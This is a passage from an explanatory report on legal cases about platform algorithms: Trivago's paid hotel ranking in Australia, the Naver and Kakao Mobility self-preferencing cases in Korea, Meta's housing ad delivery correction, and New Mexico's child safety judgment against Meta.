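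Using the power occasionally would also make threats to use it more believable. TikTok gave up its rewards programme within two days of the Commission's warning, perhaps because it took the threat seriously. A company that has seen the Commission issue no orders for years might decide to wait.

On the other hand, an early order gives the company little time to defend itself. TikTok had two days to argue against suspension, whereas companies get at least 14 to answer preliminary findings. Two days may be enough to discuss a voucher scheme, but would be far too few to test a claim about how a recommender system affects teenagers. The Commission spent two and a half years building the tools for its own tests. If a court threw out a hurried order, as happened in the IMS Health case, companies would have less reason to fear the next one.

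It is also hard to say what an early order against a feed should require. TikTok could switch off a new programme, and Meta could go back to the terms it used before 15 October 2025, but TikTok's main feed has no earlier version that the Commission considers safe. An order to redesign the feed would be based on provisional evidence and would change what every user in the EU sees.

A narrower order could avoid much of this difficulty. The Commission might forbid TikTok from switching off its dispersion safeguard for minors in the EU, as TikTok did for 10% of its American users, or require a night-time break that teenagers cannot dismiss. Investigators could check the break with a test account. To check the safeguard, they would need TikTok's records of which users it placed in each experiment, so the Commission would have to demand those records along with the order.

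## Ranking algorithms in court: Trivago in Australia, Naver and Kakao Mobility in South Korea

The European Commission decides the cases it investigates, so judges see the technical evidence only if a company appeals. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had to persuade a judge from the start that Trivago, a hotel comparison website, had misled the public about its ranking. In South Korea, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) can impose fines itself, but the internet company Naver and the taxi app company Kakao Mobility challenged its decisions in court.

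| Company | Accusation | Fine or penalty | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | Misled users about the hotel offer it highlighted | A$44.7 million | Breach upheld on appeal in 2020, penalty set in 2022 |
| Naver | Favoured sellers on its own marketplace | KRW 26.6 billion | Back before the Seoul High Court since April 2026 |
| Kakao Mobility | Favoured its affiliated taxis | KRW 27.1 billion | Annulled in May 2025; the KFTC has appealed |

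### How payments entered the hotel ranking

Trivago collects hotel offers from booking sites, which pay it each time a user clicks on one of their offers, whether or not the user then books. The sites bid the amount of this payment, called the cost per click. For each hotel, Trivago showed one offer in large green type with white space around it. Three more appeared beside it in smaller type, and users could see others by clicking a "More Deals" button. Trivago's television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price".

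*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on liability, explains how the algorithm chose the green offer. It gave every offer a composite score and picked the offer with the highest. The price of the room and the payment per click mattered most. The algorithm first adjusted the payment by a "priority modifier", which depended heavily on a score for the booking site's web page. It ignored features of the offer itself, such as free breakfast. Trivago also left out any offer whose payment fell below a secret minimum, however cheap the room was.

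Trivago's real weights are secret, but an invented formula can show how an offer with a higher payment per click can outrank a cheaper one. Suppose an offer's score is 300 minus its price plus five times its payment per click, and the minimum payment is A$0.30.

| Booking site | Price | Payment per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A$200 | A$0.50 | 102.5 |
| B | A$204 | A$2.00 | 106 |
| C | A$240 | A$3.00 | 75 |
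| D | A$190 | A$0.20 | Excluded |

Site B gets the green position, although Site A offers the same room for A$4 less. C pays the most per click, but its price is too high to win. D has the cheapest room and would have scored 111, but users never see its offer.

### What the experts received and how they gave evidence

The ACCC used a compulsory notice to get data from Trivago before suing it in August 2018 (the date in the ACCC's case summary). The data showed how strongly the layout guided users. Over about 13 months, they clicked on a green offer in 20.0 million visits but displayed the "More Deals" list in only 4.7 million.

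Victor Bajanov, from the data analytics firm Quantium, was the ACCC's computer science expert. Trivago hired David Parkes, a Harvard professor. Trivago provided data on hotel searches in four Australian cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018, including the offers that the algorithm had left out.

Bajanov did not at first have the weights in Trivago's formula, so he reverse engineered them by comparing the inputs with the resulting scores. Parkes had the real weights. On two of the three dates, both sets of weights showed that price affected the score more than any other input did. Investigators with good records of inputs and outputs could therefore identify the most influential input without the secret weights.

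The experts exchanged four reports and then wrote a joint one, which listed their agreements and disagreements on nine questions. Blue text marked calculations that Bajanov had not verified. At the trial in September 2019, the experts gave evidence together. They took the questions in order, each man made a short opening statement, and the lawyers then questioned them both. This helped Justice Moshinsky see whether the experts disagreed about the facts or were answering different questions.

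The judge closed the courtroom for this session because the experts could hardly discuss the algorithm without revealing commercial secrets. Only limited passages of their reports were confidential, and he wrote his judgment to avoid them. Anyone can therefore read which inputs the algorithm used and how much the experts thought each one mattered, but not the weights or the minimum payment.

Lawyers suggested that each expert was biased, much as X has objected to experts in the Paris investigation. The judge considered both independent. He criticised Parkes's reports for not describing the role of Keystone Strategy, a firm that had helped Parkes substantially, but he was satisfied that the opinions were Parkes's own. The judge was well placed to assess this because a second expert had studied the same data and could point out mistakes.

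### Why the experts disagreed about the payment

The main disagreement was about how much the payment per click mattered. Bajanov trained a machine learning model to predict which offers had won, and measured how much each input contributed to its predictions. Parkes changed the inputs in Trivago's own formula and recorded how this affected the winner. Their estimates of relative importance were far apart:

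| Input | Bajanov | Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

The invented example shows how both results can be correct. Sites A and B charge almost the same price, so B wins because of its payment, and Bajanov's model would detect this. But if B raised its price to A$208, its score would fall to 102 and A would win. Parkes measured this kind of effect.

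Parkes compared the problem to renting an apartment in his neighbourhood. Landlords there have to charge similar rents to attract any visitors, so natural light might matter more than rent in a statistical model. He said it would be silly to conclude that rent doesn't matter. Bajanov used the example of a 100-metre race, where age may explain much of the difference in times across a large group but is less useful for predicting which of the fastest runners will win.

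The judge did not choose between the experts' methods. They agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and even by Parkes's figures the payment was the second most important input. That was enough for a case about what Trivago had told its users. If the law had required the ACCC to prove that payments mattered more than price, the judge would have had to decide which question was the right one.

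### How often a dearer offer came first

The experts compared the price of the green offer in each hotel listing with the lowest price in the data. They agreed that the green offer was more expensive in 66.8% of listings and matched the lowest price in the other 33.2%. This was the most damaging figure, and the judge adopted it.

When the green offer was not the cheapest, differences in payment per click explained the choice more than any other factor. In 95.9% of these cases, the site with the green offer had bid more per click than the site with the cheapest offer.

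The problem was often smaller than the 66.8% figure suggests. The green offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of all listings, including those where the prices were equal. But it cost over 5% more than the cheapest offer in about 21% of listings, and over 10% more in about 11%. Parkes called the payment a tiebreaker between similar prices, but the judge doubted that this word suited cases where the prices differed substantially.

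The figure also covers offers that Trivago had excluded, so the cheaper room was sometimes missing from the website. An investigator who only ran searches on Trivago could not have found these cases. Finding them without Trivago's own records would have required checking every booking site at the same moment, so the records made the evidence much stronger.

### Whether a high payment meant a better room

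Trivago also argued in its defence that the green offer might be better even when it was more expensive. Parkes searched the site on three days in July and August 2019 and found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. He compared features such as free cancellation, Wi-Fi and breakfast, and found that the green offers were better by a statistically significant margin. Since the algorithm did not use these features, he inferred that the booking sites' payments to Trivago reflected them. A booking site with an attractive offer expects more clicks to become bookings, so it can afford to pay more per click.

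This explanation is plausible, but a site might also bid more because it earns a higher commission on the same room. Bajanov pointed out that neither expert could see how the booking sites set their bids. The judge agreed and did not accept Parkes's inference. He added that Parkes had not put a value on the extra features and had left the excluded offers out of his analysis. Trivago's economist, Patrick Smith, supported the same theory but had not tested it with data, and the judge gave his opinion very little weight.

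Trivago also made its case harder by calling no employees as witnesses. It had told the ACCC and the booking sites that its web page score measured the quality of a site's page for users. The judge refused to accept this without a witness who knew how the score worked. Even Parkes could not analyse how Trivago calculated the score.

### The appeal and the penalty

Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020 (*Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*). Trivago had argued that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it was based on the algorithm's results and not its source code. The judges answered that Trivago had given no convincing reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from its outcomes.

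The Trivago case supports outcome testing, but with limits. Bajanov had detailed records of the inputs as well as the results, and Trivago's own expert agreed that the payment best explained why a more expensive offer won. A court might be less willing to draw conclusions from a few hundred test accounts if the company's expert disputed them.

Trivago also argued that the ACCC had to prove that the algorithm chose offers "primarily" by payment. The judges held that it was enough to show that many green offers were neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. The ACCC had also shown that the algorithm gave payments significant weight. The burden of proof stayed with the ACCC, but the judges noted that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked and had chosen not to call its staff as witnesses.

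The Federal Court of Australia set Trivago's penalty at A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Trivago had proposed up to A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. This time, Trivago's executives gave written evidence, and its chief data officer apologised to Australian consumers.

Between December 2016 and September 2019, about 57 million clicks on green offers, or about 54% of the total, went to an offer that was not the cheapest. These clicks earned Trivago about A$92 million, which is A$53 million to A$58 million more than it would have earned if users had clicked on the cheapest offers instead. Allowing for cancellations, consumers paid about A$30 million more for their rooms than the cheapest offers would have cost. Some of that money may have bought better rooms or extras such as breakfast, on which Trivago had no precise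 data.

The penalty was smaller than the extra revenue Trivago earned by misleading people, but it was severe relative to the company's profit. Trivago spent most of its Australian revenue on advertising and put its net income from the country at only about A$6.7 million for 2017 to 2019.

### Naver and its own marketplace

Naver, a South Korean search company, runs Naver Shopping, a comparison service that ranks products from many online marketplaces, including Naver's own, Smart Store. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that Naver had repeatedly changed the ranking algorithm between February 2012 and August 2020 to favour Smart Store sellers. The KFTC decided the case in October 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court remanded Fair Trade Commission sanction against Naver*, and formally imposed a fine of KRW 26.6 billion (about $18 million) in January 2021.

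Under competition law, the KFTC accused Naver of abusing its dominant position by discriminating against sellers on other marketplaces. Ranking one's own products above competitors' is known as self-preferencing. The KFTC also accused Naver of deceiving shoppers to win their business.

The Seoul High Court upheld the whole decision in December 2022. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Loses Lawsuit to Cancel 26.6 Billion KRW Fine*, the court reasoned that shoppers expected results suited to their needs, but Naver had steered them towards its own stores.

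On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment. According to a summary by Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver, the court held that a dominant platform has no general duty to treat other companies' products like its own. The KFTC had to show a specific risk to competition, such as higher prices, less innovation or fewer effective competitors. The High Court had asked only whether such harm could be ruled out entirely.

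The Supreme Court also wanted proof of causation. Competing marketplaces had kept growing, and promising new ones had entered the market. Suppose Smart Store's sales tripled while all online sales doubled. The algorithm might explain the difference, but so might lower fees or better service for sellers. Experiments that showed some shoppers the old ranking and others the new one could measure how many sales each change moved to Smart Store. They would be less useful for showing whether a competing marketplace would eventually have to raise its prices or close.

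The KFTC's evidence of purpose had a different weakness. It relied on five changes to the algorithm, which the Supreme Court said the KFTC had picked from dozens made over the period. If five of 40 changes had helped Smart Store, for example, they would prove little if 20 of the others had hurt it, but would look suspicious if none had. An authority that wants to prove purpose therefore needs a complete log of changes, with the reasons engineers gave at the time. The European Commission's retention order for X may preserve such records, at least for changes made after January 2025.

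The KFTC had also pointed out that Naver studied how the changes would affect the ranking. The Supreme Court regarded this as normal work for a search company and refused to infer a bad motive from it. That is sensible, because companies would have a reason to stop testing if it counted against them. A message in which a manager rejected a more accurate ranking because it hurt Smart Store would be much better evidence of one.

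The case resumed at the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026, as Lee (2026) reported in *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*. The KFTC could still try to show a specific effect on competition, but it would have to reconstruct the market as it was between 2012 and 2020.

### Kakao Mobility and its affiliated taxis

Kakao Mobility runs the Kakao T app, which had about 90% of the South Korean market for taxi-hailing apps. The company also has a network of affiliated taxis, Kakao T Blue, with about 74% of the franchised taxi market. Passengers can pay a fee for a Blue taxi or make a free general call. The dispute was about the general calls, which both affiliated and independent drivers can answer.

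In February 2023 the KFTC decided that Kakao Mobility had secretly adjusted its dispatch algorithm to give affiliated drivers priority and so expand its network. It found that the algorithm sent less profitable trips of under one kilometre to independent drivers, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The KFTC first announced a fine of KRW 25.7 billion and later set it at KRW 27.1 billion (about $20 million).

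The main technical argument was about the acceptance rate, the share of calls that a driver takes (Asia Business Daily, *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*). Kakao Mobility said it used this rate to stop drivers from picking only the most attractive trips and to help passengers find a taxi (Asia Business Daily, *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment... Plans Administrative Lawsuit"*).

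Such a rule could help both passengers and affiliated drivers. Suppose affiliated drivers accept 80% of calls and independent drivers accept 40%. A system that favors drivers with high acceptance rates will send more calls to affiliated drivers, even if it doesn't use affiliation as an input. Passengers will also wait less, because fewer drivers turn them down.

Investigators could compare affiliated and independent drivers who have the same acceptance rate and are equally close to the passenger. If the affiliated drivers still received more calls, Kakao Mobility's explanation would be incomplete. If they didn't, the KFTC could still argue that the company chose its dispatch rule because it knew the rule would favour affiliated drivers. To support that argument, the KFTC would need internal messages or evidence that another rule would have served passengers just as well.

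On 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the accompanying orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. Chambers reports that the court was not convinced that Kakao Mobility had unlawfully discriminated. MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling* reports that the KFTC appealed to the Supreme Court. The Naver judgment came five months after the High Court's ruling and will probably make that appeal harder to win.

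Kakao Mobility is on trial in a separate criminal case over "call blocking". Prosecutors accuse the company and its executives of making unreasonable demands of smaller taxi franchises and cutting off calls to those that refused. In June 2026 the defence argued that even a monopolist cannot be forced to share the source of its competitive strength, according to 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해"* (2026). The company's purpose may be easier to prove in this case, because cutting off calls after a franchise refuses a demand is easier to interpret than changing a ranking formula.

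조 (2026), in *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*, describes court battles over fines that last for years and can cost billions of won in large cases. Companies pay most of that cost themselves, even when they get the fine cancelled. The announcement of a penalty can also damage a company's reputation and disrupt its business long before a court examines the evidence.

### Misleading users and harming competition

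The ACCC had much less to prove than the KFTC. It had to show that Trivago's website and advertisements led ordinary users to believe something false. It did not need to prove that Trivago meant to mislead anyone or that any particular user had been misled. Estimates of consumers' losses came later, when the judge set the penalty. The KFTC's competition case, by contrast, depended on why Naver changed its algorithm and on what would have happened to other marketplaces if it hadn't.

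But the type of charge does not fully explain the different results, because the KFTC's deception theory against Naver also failed. According to Kim & Chang, the Supreme Court relied on the fact that Naver had told users which factors affected its ranking and let them sort by price or number of reviews. The court thought the average consumer would not judge a product by Naver's ranking alone. In another case, the KFTC accused Naver of giving extra weight to some of its own videos. According to DigitalToday, the High Court accepted that this was an attempt to make users think the videos were better than they were, but the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning.

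Trivago had made similar disclosures. Users could sort by price, and from October 2017 they could hover over a button to read that "compensation" from booking sites affected the ranking. The Australian judge found this wording opaque because it did not clearly explain who paid whom or how much the payment mattered. From April 2019 the site displayed the words "How payments to us affect ranking", but he still found its presentation misleading.

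He also had evidence from Robert Slonim, an economist at the University of Sydney, that many people who face too many options take the first acceptable one. Trivago's click figures were consistent with this. Without similar evidence about Naver's users, it is hard to know whether they were more careful than Trivago's or the Korean court expected more of them.

Trivago was also easier to catch because it had promised the best price, which an expert can check against a list of prices. Naver's promise about its default ranking was closer to relevance, which has no such benchmark. A consumer authority has less to disprove when a company says little about how it ranks results.

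The Australian remedy was correspondingly narrow. The court banned Trivago for five years from presenting its top offers as the cheapest or most attractive when they were not. It did not ban Trivago from using payments in its ranking, so Trivago could keep its algorithm if it described the results honestly.

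## Two US cases against Meta: housing advertisements and child safety

In two American cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, governments sought to change the company's algorithms, whereas the Australian court left Trivago's ranking algorithm unchanged. In 2022 the US Justice Department got Meta to change how it delivers housing advertisements and to meet numerical targets. In 2026 the state of New Mexico won a trial over child safety with the help of Meta's internal documents, but the judge refused to order any change to how Meta recommends content.

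### Testing who sees an advertisement

The Fair Housing Act bans housing discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing housing advertisements. This was easy to prove, because anyone who bought an advertisement could see the option. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook limited the targeting options for housing advertisements.

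That settlement did not cover how Facebook's software decides which people in an advertiser's chosen audience will see the advertisement, according to Claims Journal (2022). Because the software makes that choice, an advertiser who wants to reach everyone in a city may reach mostly men, or mostly white people, without knowing it.

Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this stage by buying advertisements. They kept the targeting the same and varied the budget or the content. Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated the viewer's likely race. They then reversed the regions in a second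 list to rule out local differences.

Both an advertisement's budget and its content skewed who saw it. The budget matters because advertisers compete in an auction for each viewer. If other companies pay more to reach women, a low-budget advertisement will go mostly to men. With identical targeting, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and those for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing advertisements were also skewed by race.

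The identical targeting makes it hard to blame the advertiser for these differences. But the researchers could not see which part of Facebook's software produced them. They also could not tell from their own advertisements how large the skew was in ordinary housing campaigns, because only Facebook had the records needed to measure it.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019 and later referred the case to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's ad delivery algorithms relied partly on sex and race. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* That sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement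 mattered because of the changes it required.

Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, for housing advertisements. *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022), written on Meta's behalf, explains that the company also dropped the tool for job and credit advertisements. Meta also had to build a new system to correct the skew in ad delivery.

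### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Variance Reduction System compares the people who could have seen a housing advertisement with the people who did. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that checked the system, sets out the definitions and the formula. The process has four steps:

1. Meta takes a sample of the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more advertisements count for more.
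2. It sorts people by sex, using their profiles, and by estimated race, using their surnames and the areas where they live. The racial categories are White, Hispanic, African American and Other.
3. It works out each group's share of the eligible audience and of the actual audience, and measures the gap between the two.
4. It raises or lowers the advertisement's chances in the auctions for later viewers to narrow the gap, and then measures again.

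The system needs an estimate of race to reduce racial skew. Removing race from the delivery algorithm might have changed little, because the pages people like and where they live can reveal much the same information.

The settlement calls the gap "variance". To calculate it, Meta takes the difference between each group's two shares, ignores the minus signs, adds the differences up and divides by two. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat, and the audiences look like this:

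| Group | Eligible audience | Actual audience, uncorrected | Actual audience, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 72% | 64% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 14% |
| African American | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Without correction, the differences are 12, 3, 7 and 2 points. They add up to 24, and the variance is half of that, 12%. For the audiences to match, 12% of the advertisement's appearances would have had to go to someone from a different group. With correction, the differences add up to 8 and the variance is 4%.

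A small group can lose a large part of its expected views even when the variance is small. African Americans see the corrected advertisement a fifth less often than expected from their share of the eligible audience. If their share had instead fallen from 15% of the eligible audience to 5% of views, and the white share had risen from 60% to 70%, the variance would be 10%. The advertisement would still pass the looser of the settlement's two tests, although African Americans would have lost two thirds of their expected views.

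### The targets and the outside reviewer

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements, rather than all of them, that had to stay within a variance of 10%, and for a smaller share that had to stay within 5%. The targets rose in three stages until December 2023 and then stayed the same. For race, the share of advertisements shown at least 300 times that had to stay within 10% rose from 69.7% to 80.1% in eight months. The targets did not cover advertisements shown fewer than 300 times.

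Guidehouse compared the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024:

| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Target, shown 300 times or more | Result | Target, shown over 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

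Meta met every target. According to an earlier Guidehouse report, it had passed the 80.1% target for race with 81.3% at the end of 2023, and its margin had since tripled. But about one in six advertisements in the larger group still had a racial variance above 10%. The table also has no figures for delivery without the system, so it can't show how much of the result came from the correction.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Every four months, Guidehouse received the totals for each advertisement and recalculated the results. For summer 2024, its figures matched Meta's exactly. This rules out an arithmetic error, but not a mistake in the totals. Guidehouse could not check the totals against the underlying records of who saw each advertisement because those records were not available.

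To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements and had Meta's software process them. Meta's samples contained almost the same mix of sexes and races as samples Guidehouse drew at random. The results depended on how confident Meta had to be before it assigned someone to a race. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

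Guidehouse also recalculated the results as if every advertisement with doubtful data had failed the test. The figure for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. This is a useful way to deal with uncertain data because it shows that the doubts would not have changed the outcome even in the worst case. Repeating the experiment by Ali and colleagues with new housing advertisements would have provided a further check that didn't depend on Meta's data.

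The settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Meta had to keep reporting until then, but the last report on the Justice Department's case page covers the period to August 2024. The page does not show whether Meta met the targets in the remaining 22 months. Neither side appears to have announced whether the system is still running.

Meta kept its rules for advertisers after the term ended. Shortly before then, it still required most housing advertisements to include all genders and all ages from 18 up. Between 28 June and 1 August, it made only minor changes to its help page on such advertisements, according to the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026). But these rules govern what advertisers may choose, so Meta could switch off the correction without changing them.

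### New Mexico's fake profile and Meta's internal documents

New Mexico's case also began with an outside test. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), the office of the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, and Torrez said sexualised content and solicitations from predators quickly flooded the account. He sued Meta in December 2023, the same month the European Commission opened its case against X.

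An undercover account can show that adults are able to find and approach a child on a platform, but not how often this happens to real children. A company can also object that the investigators designed the profile to attract predators. The fake profile helped New Mexico start the case, but by the time the judge wrote the findings of fact, the state had much better evidence, and the findings do not mention the profile.

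In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before the trial. This process, called discovery, gave New Mexico access to what Meta's employees had written to each other. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes several of these records:

| Date | Record | Content |
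|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Internal report | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications are "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Test of Instagram's recommendations | 26% of the people recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | Employee's chat message | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
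| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | Engagement plays an especially large part in ranking for teenagers |

The judgment does not provide the context needed to interpret some of these figures. If teenagers also made up 25% of the people Instagram recommended to ordinary adults, 26% for groomers would mean the system had hardly reacted to their interests. If the usual figure was 5%, the system was actively helping them find children. Even the first case would be bad for Meta, because its staff had identified these users as groomers and the software was still recommending teenagers to them.

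Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, explained in testimony how this could happen. He said the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and if someone's interest is little girls, "it will be really good at connecting you with little ...". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that its ranking had become more sophisticated at identifying what people are interested in. He meant to describe a useful product, but the same ability makes Béjar's account plausible.

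Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, testified that Meta's software predicts what each user is most likely to engage with and that the company sets this goal. Meta could choose other goals, for example by asking users more often what they value or by measuring results over a longer period. This answered a possible defence that the harm came only from what users wanted. It also meant the state didn't have to explain why the system had shown a particular child a particular post.

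### The verdict on deception

The court divided the case in two. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claim that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The internal documents were especially useful for this claim because jurors could compare what Meta had told the public with what its employees knew. The consumer case against Trivago was similar, except that the Australian regulator compared the company's promise with prices.

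Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that the jury took less than a day to find against Meta. The judge told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been informed. The jury decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

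The figure of 75,000 is about 38% of the 195,453 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who, according to Meta's own data, were monthly Instagram users in March 2024. It is hard to check because nobody can observe how many teenagers would have avoided Instagram if they had known more about it, and many might have joined anyway because their friends were there. But the jurors did not have to find that any of the 75,000 had suffered harm.

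The New Mexico Department of Justice told Quartz that this was the first time a state had won a trial against a major technology company over child safety claims. Meta said it would appeal, and that it works hard to keep people safe and is "clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors".

### Whether social media caused the harm

In May 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. New Mexico courts have applied the idea to a smoky junkyard and a leaking sewage plant. To win this claim, the state had to prove that Meta had contributed to actual harm, which was much harder than proving deception.

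Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's school students together with earlier medical studies. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health concern. The figures imply that almost half of the age group had a concern, so the definition must have been broad.

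Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time cannot easily separate cause from effect. His estimates also covered all platforms, not just Meta's. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies have not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. Jean Twenge, a witness for the state, replied that most studies that follow the same teenagers over time support a causal link, as do experiments in which people cut back on social media.

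Biedscheid sided with the state. He thought Meta's experts had applied too restrictive a standard and that he should consider the evidence as a whole, including the internal documents and the testimony of doctors and teachers. This is a reasonable approach for a civil court, which has to decide what is more likely than not and can't wait for scientists to agree. He also wrote that, even without the percentages, it was highly probable that features encouraging use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

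Meta argued that other companies were responsible too. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's intimate pictures. The judge accepted these facts but held that Meta only had to be a substantial cause of the harm. He relied on school staff who said that Instagram gave them the most trouble. Their testimony supports his view that how children use a platform matters as well as how long they use it, but it is weak evidence for comparing companies.

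Meta had also compared itself to a factory to limit what the court could order, arguing that a judge may make a polluting factory clean up its emissions but may not close it. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the content as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

### Immunity, free speech and the limits of the remedy

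Meta's main legal defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of what other people post. Biedscheid rejected this defence because the state was suing over the platforms' design, not particular posts. He found no binding precedent but followed several courts elsewhere. One had allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously.

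The defence was much more successful on the remedy. New Mexico wanted the judge to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms and to features such as autoplay. He refused because this would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. Such an order would have raised problems under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

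It is awkward to hold a company liable for a design but not order it to change that design. On appeal, Meta can argue that if ordering it to change its recommendations would interfere with protected speech, so does making it pay a large sum for them. New Mexico can answer that the payment leaves Meta free to arrange its feeds as it likes. The European Commission faces no such barrier to ordering changes under the DSA, and it asks for this kind of redesign in its preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook.

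Instead, Biedscheid ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million. The state had sought $3.7 billion, which Meta said exceeded the court's authority (MLex, *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*). Biedscheid rejected the state's 15-year plan because it would have paid for harms that do not exist yet.

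He did order some changes to the platforms in New Mexico. WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and mandatory warnings. The time limit, about three hours a day, would affect the heaviest users, since the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month.

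But a time limit for minors only works if Meta knows who is a minor. The judge told the company to improve its age checks and to ask for proof of age when it believes a user is under 13. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* explains that he could not go further because a federal children's privacy law restricts the data that companies may collect from young children. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult may still escape the time limit.

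Numerical targets like those for housing advertisements could have addressed the problem that Meta's own staff had measured more directly. For example, an order could have required Meta to cut the share of teenagers among the people it recommends to suspected groomers from 26% to below 1%, with an outside reviewer checking the figures. Biedscheid would probably have seen such an order as interference with the algorithm. In the housing case, Meta had agreed to the correction, so no court had to decide whether it could impose one.

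A settlement may therefore achieve more than a judgment. On 26 August, less than three weeks after the ruling, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook to end the trial of a child safety case brought by states, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico judgment. A separate New Mexico case about Facebook users' privacy led to a $25 billion penalty in October, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

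### Discovery compared with a written request

When a company answers a regulator's written questions, its lawyers choose the words with the regulator in mind. If a regulator had asked Meta in 2020 how it protected children from unwanted contact, the company could have truthfully listed its safeguards. The employee who told a colleague that one feature caused 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors was not writing for a regulator.

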